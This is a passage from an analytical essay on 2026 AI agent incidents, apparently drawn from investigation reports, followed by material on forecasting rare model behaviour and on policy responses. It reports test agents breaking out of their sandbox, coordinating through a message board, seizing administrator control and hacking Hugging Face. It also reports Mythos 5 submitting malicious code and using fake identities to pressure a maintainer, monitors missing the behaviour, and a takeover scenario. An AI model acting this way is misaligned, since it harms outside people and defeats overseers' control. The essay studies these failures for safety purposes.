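The causes of the incident were linked, as were the disconnections in the Iberian blackout. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in. Agents stuck on an impossible exercise kept trying, looked for other tools and so found one another. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (about 22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Each unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come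 up there as one that some model had solved.

The attack also did not depend on the agent that started the main message board. Another agent had set up a similar board five hours earlier, and agents in training had done the same in May. By the test that separates triggers from vulnerabilities, the agent that started the main board was a replaceable trigger, and the vulnerabilities were the shared software store and the impossible exercises.

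There were several warnings. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. An alarm on 27 June led staff to agents that were using a board to move through the network, but the staff let the test continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the software store. The staff took the store offline, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents found another way to exchange messages.

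Someone who had all these facts in early July could have forecast another breakout within weeks. They might even have put Hugging Face on a short list of targets, because agents had used strangers' exposed credentials there in May. However, OpenAI worked out much of this only afterwards, and its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

METR's conclusions cover only 7 to 13 July. Its investigators could not run the research model that did most of the damage, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. Readers on the forum LessWrong criticised these limits in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. A member of the forum's team wrote there that people had expected deceptive, ruthless pursuit of arbitrary goals "in the macro", but admitted to not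 having accurately predicted the details.

### The attack on a software project

Later that month, AISI compared two simulated networks by asking agents to break into them. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

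Of the ten runs, nine were by Mythos 5, out of 43 in which AISI tested it (about 21%), and one was by GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. These rates are a rough guide to how often each model would do this, because the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions and accounts online, and later agents found and used them.

Theorists had predicted that a model might deceive people as a means to some other goal. In a similar earlier case described by Anthropic (2026), an agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of another project after he rejected its code, to make him change his mind. But AISI did not anticipate that agents would use their internet access against real people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

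Some of the instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. This does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

In October, AISI and Anthropic published further analyses in which they replayed the incident from partway through. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). These replays began after the model had got into difficulty, so 83% is not the chance that a fresh run will lead to an attack.

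AISI also edited the model's notes to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. When asked separately, the model often agreed that attacking would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that AISI describes this as motivated reasoning, in which a model produces bad arguments for continuing its task. AISI found similar behaviour in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but only in hacking tests.

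Anthropic reached a similar view of its own four incidents. It considers them more severe cases of known problems, recklessness and biased reasoning, and concedes that its pre-release tests gave no warning. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the situation was real. In April it had corrected its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to say that some of its conclusions covered only failures similar to those already found. Anthropic (2026) was right to add this, because a risk estimate based on known failures leaves out those not yet found.

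### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the small test to estimate how bad the worst of those billions of queries will be.

The forecast starts with each query's elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular harmful behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, researchers can calculate *p* from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, so they can measure a one-in-a-billion chance without generating a billion answers.

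They convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Write *S*(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, its logarithm falls in nearly a straight line:

ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*, with *a* below zero

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the highest scores in the test. Among *n* queries, about one should score above the level at which *S*(ψ) = 1/*n*, so the forecast for the worst query is

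ψ_*n* = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

and converting the score back gives *p*_*n* = exp(−exp(−ψ_*n*)).

Each tenfold increase in queries therefore multiplies −ln *p*_*n* by the same fraction. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a *p* of 10⁻⁹ and the worst of 1,000 has a *p* of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase.

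| Number of queries | Chance of the behaviour on the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | About 1 in 60 |

The developer would almost certainly not see the behaviour in a test of 1,000 queries, but could still forecast that someone among a million users will find a query that often produces it.

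Jones and colleagues checked the method by forecasting from small samples and then measuring samples up to a thousand times the size. They tested it on behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. For harmful information, 86% of their forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the measured value. That is accurate enough to show that a model needs better safeguards before release, though a forecast of one in 60 could correspond to a true value anywhere from one in six to one in 600.

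The method cannot cover behaviours that nobody has thought to measure, because *p* has no value until someone defines the behaviour and a way to recognise it. Before July 2026, for example, a researcher could have measured how often an agent looks for an answer key, but would have had no reason to measure how often hundreds of agents organise research on a scorer.

Even for a known behaviour, the test queries have to resemble the ones the model gets after release. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs with serious attacks on real systems, or one in 69 million. AISI found such attacks in nine of 43 runs of Mythos 5. Most of Anthropic's transcripts involved no hacking and no internet access, so its rate is a poor guide to runs that involve both.

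The extrapolation also assumes that queries are independent. METR looked at 533 agents already using the message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. If each agent had decided independently, with a 1% chance of joining, about five would have joined. Tests of single agents cannot measure how agents behave when they can influence one another.

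### One decisive catastrophe or accumulated harm

Much of the writing about extreme AI risk is about a single decisive event, such as a very capable system escaping control and disabling all opposition. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different, accumulative path. On this path, AI-driven manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of trust each do limited damage, but together they weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. A planner who watches only for the decisive event would then miss the shrinking safety margin.

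The main objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario is that societies repair damage. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people within a few years, and European society recovered. Harms can accumulate to the point of collapse only if they arrive faster than people can repair them. Kasirzadeh describes how this could happen but does not measure whether it is happening.

In a simple model, the disagreement depends on how fast AI adds damage and how fast society repairs it. If AI adds *h* units of damage a year and society repairs a fraction *r* of the total each year, the damage levels off at about *h*/*r*. With *h* = 4 and *r* = 0.5, it levels off at 8. If the collapse threshold is 10, society survives, but once damage reaches 8, a shock of more than 2 units would destroy it. If *r* falls to 0.35, the damage passes 10 even without a shock.

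Kasirzadeh's argument is strongest for harms that reduce *r*, such as manipulation that stops voters and officials from agreeing on what has gone wrong. The accumulative path is not a forecast, because nobody has measured either number for a whole society, but it is a good reason to protect institutions that repair damage.

The two paths can also combine. Cotra describes a scenario in which agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring in newer models and gradually gain control as staff hand over more work. The final seizure of power would be decisive, but it would depend on access accumulated over months or years. In August, she guessed that agents would probably be able to set up such an operation within six months, but she does not give a date for a takeover.

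### Preparing for an incident

Preparations differ in how much they depend on somebody naming the failure in advance.

| Preparation | Does it depend on naming the trigger? | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating tests and monitoring them live | Isolation does not; monitors partly do | AISI contained its incident within an hour of an alert; most evidence on newer monitors comes from replays |
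| Staged or withheld release | No, once in place | Internal use revealed problems before wider release, but both 2026 incidents happened in testing |
| Duty to report incidents | Partly, because the law lists what counts | Disclosures have led to fixes; little evidence on legal duties |
| Government access before release | Largely, because testers choose what to look for | Testers have found serious failures, but not reliably before release |
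| US–China incident channel | No | None yet |

Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the best case for monitoring in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He points out that the agents reached real systems in different ways. OpenAI's agents broke out, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. In every case, he says, nobody was monitoring the agents properly.

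General security measures did limit the damage. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour, though the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face shut out the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who they were. Like nuclear plant operators who follow symptom-based procedures, the company could respond before it had a diagnosis. OpenAI's alarm of 27 June also worked, but staff let the test continue.

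Monitors that use AI to judge a model's behaviour are less dependable. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but it built them after those incidents, so their success is little evidence that they would catch the next unfamiliar failure. A monitor that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

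Retraining a model against a known failure defends against a particular trigger, and there is some evidence that it works. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did serious harm in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement, but 30% is still far too high to rely on retraining. The newer models did serious harm only after stating that they thought the situation was simulated.

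**Staged release** limits how many people can misuse a model and how many systems it can damage, whatever goes wrong. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring, after an initial 24-hour review. This is good evidence that gradual release can reveal failures that tests miss.

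Withholding a model does not make it safe, though. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release. People can also get around access restrictions. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an automated summary in a database of AI incidents, records that unauthorised users gained access to the restricted model through a contractor.

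Incident reports help planners estimate how much their lists of causes leave out. If each of the four organisations Martin compares counts as one case, accidental connection appears twice, while a breakout and deliberate access appear once each. The Good–Turing estimate then gives a 2 in 4 chance that the next case will have a new cause, but four cases are far too few for a reliable number. METR has documented dozens more incidents and wants companies to log every incident and let outsiders investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

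Voluntary disclosure has already produced some results. AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the people they had contacted. In August, Anthropic searched old transcripts and found an incident from January that nobody had noticed.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But two of the four categories of incident apply only if someone is killed or injured, so a break-in that hurts nobody might not count. A requirement to report every unauthorised action against an outside system would depend less on lawmakers guessing how AI systems will fail.

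**Government access** gives outsiders a chance to find what a developer missed. AISI's discovery of the attack on a software project is the best evidence that this works, although AISI's own test caused the incident. The legal publication Lawfare reports that a June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary arrangement letting the government see leading models up to 30 days before release. Voluntary access can lapse, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give AISI one of its later models before release.

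Testing is also better at finding what a model can do than what it will do. AISI calls finding what a model will do a "significantly harder scientific problem", because testers have to create the situations in which it would misbehave. Thirty days of access will help most with dangers that testers already know how to measure.

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, according to Axios. There is no public report that either country has used it. The channel could be useful whatever the cause of an incident. For example, a government could explain that an attack came from a runaway test and not from its army, but only if it knew that in time. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

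Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports that a bipartisan bill in the US Congress would give the government an emergency "kill switch" for AI. The same delay would limit the switch's usefulness, because officials would have to know that a system was failing before shutting it down, even though they wouldn't need to know why.

### Whether to slow development

Slowing down also protects against failures nobody has identified. Anthropic argues that safety and security research needs time to keep up with capabilities, and supports a coordinated slowdown that outsiders can verify. AISI's admission about internet access is direct evidence for this argument, because a precaution that was adequate for earlier models became inadequate before anyone reviewed it.

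Slower progress also reduces the buffer a developer needs. At half the present pace, eight months of warning would require a factor of 2.2 instead of 4.7.

The case against slowing is strongest when only one company does it, because that company may leave the most capable models to less careful developers. OpenAI paused some of its work after the break-in, and Axios reported that it delayed the release of its Astra model. But OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to become comparably capable soon.

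Defenders also need strong models to find flaws before attackers do. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, considers the Hugging Face incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. This is a better argument against restricting access than against slowing the development of new models, because a slowdown would give defenders more time to use the models they have.

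A slowdown may not have been necessary to prevent the 2026 incidents. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four, and AISI could have restricted internet access. Those fixes require much less than a slowdown and should come first. A coordinated slowdown is worth more if new kinds of failure keep appearing faster than developers can fix the old ones. Full incident records could show whether that is happening. Extra time would help only if companies used it. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of its software store.
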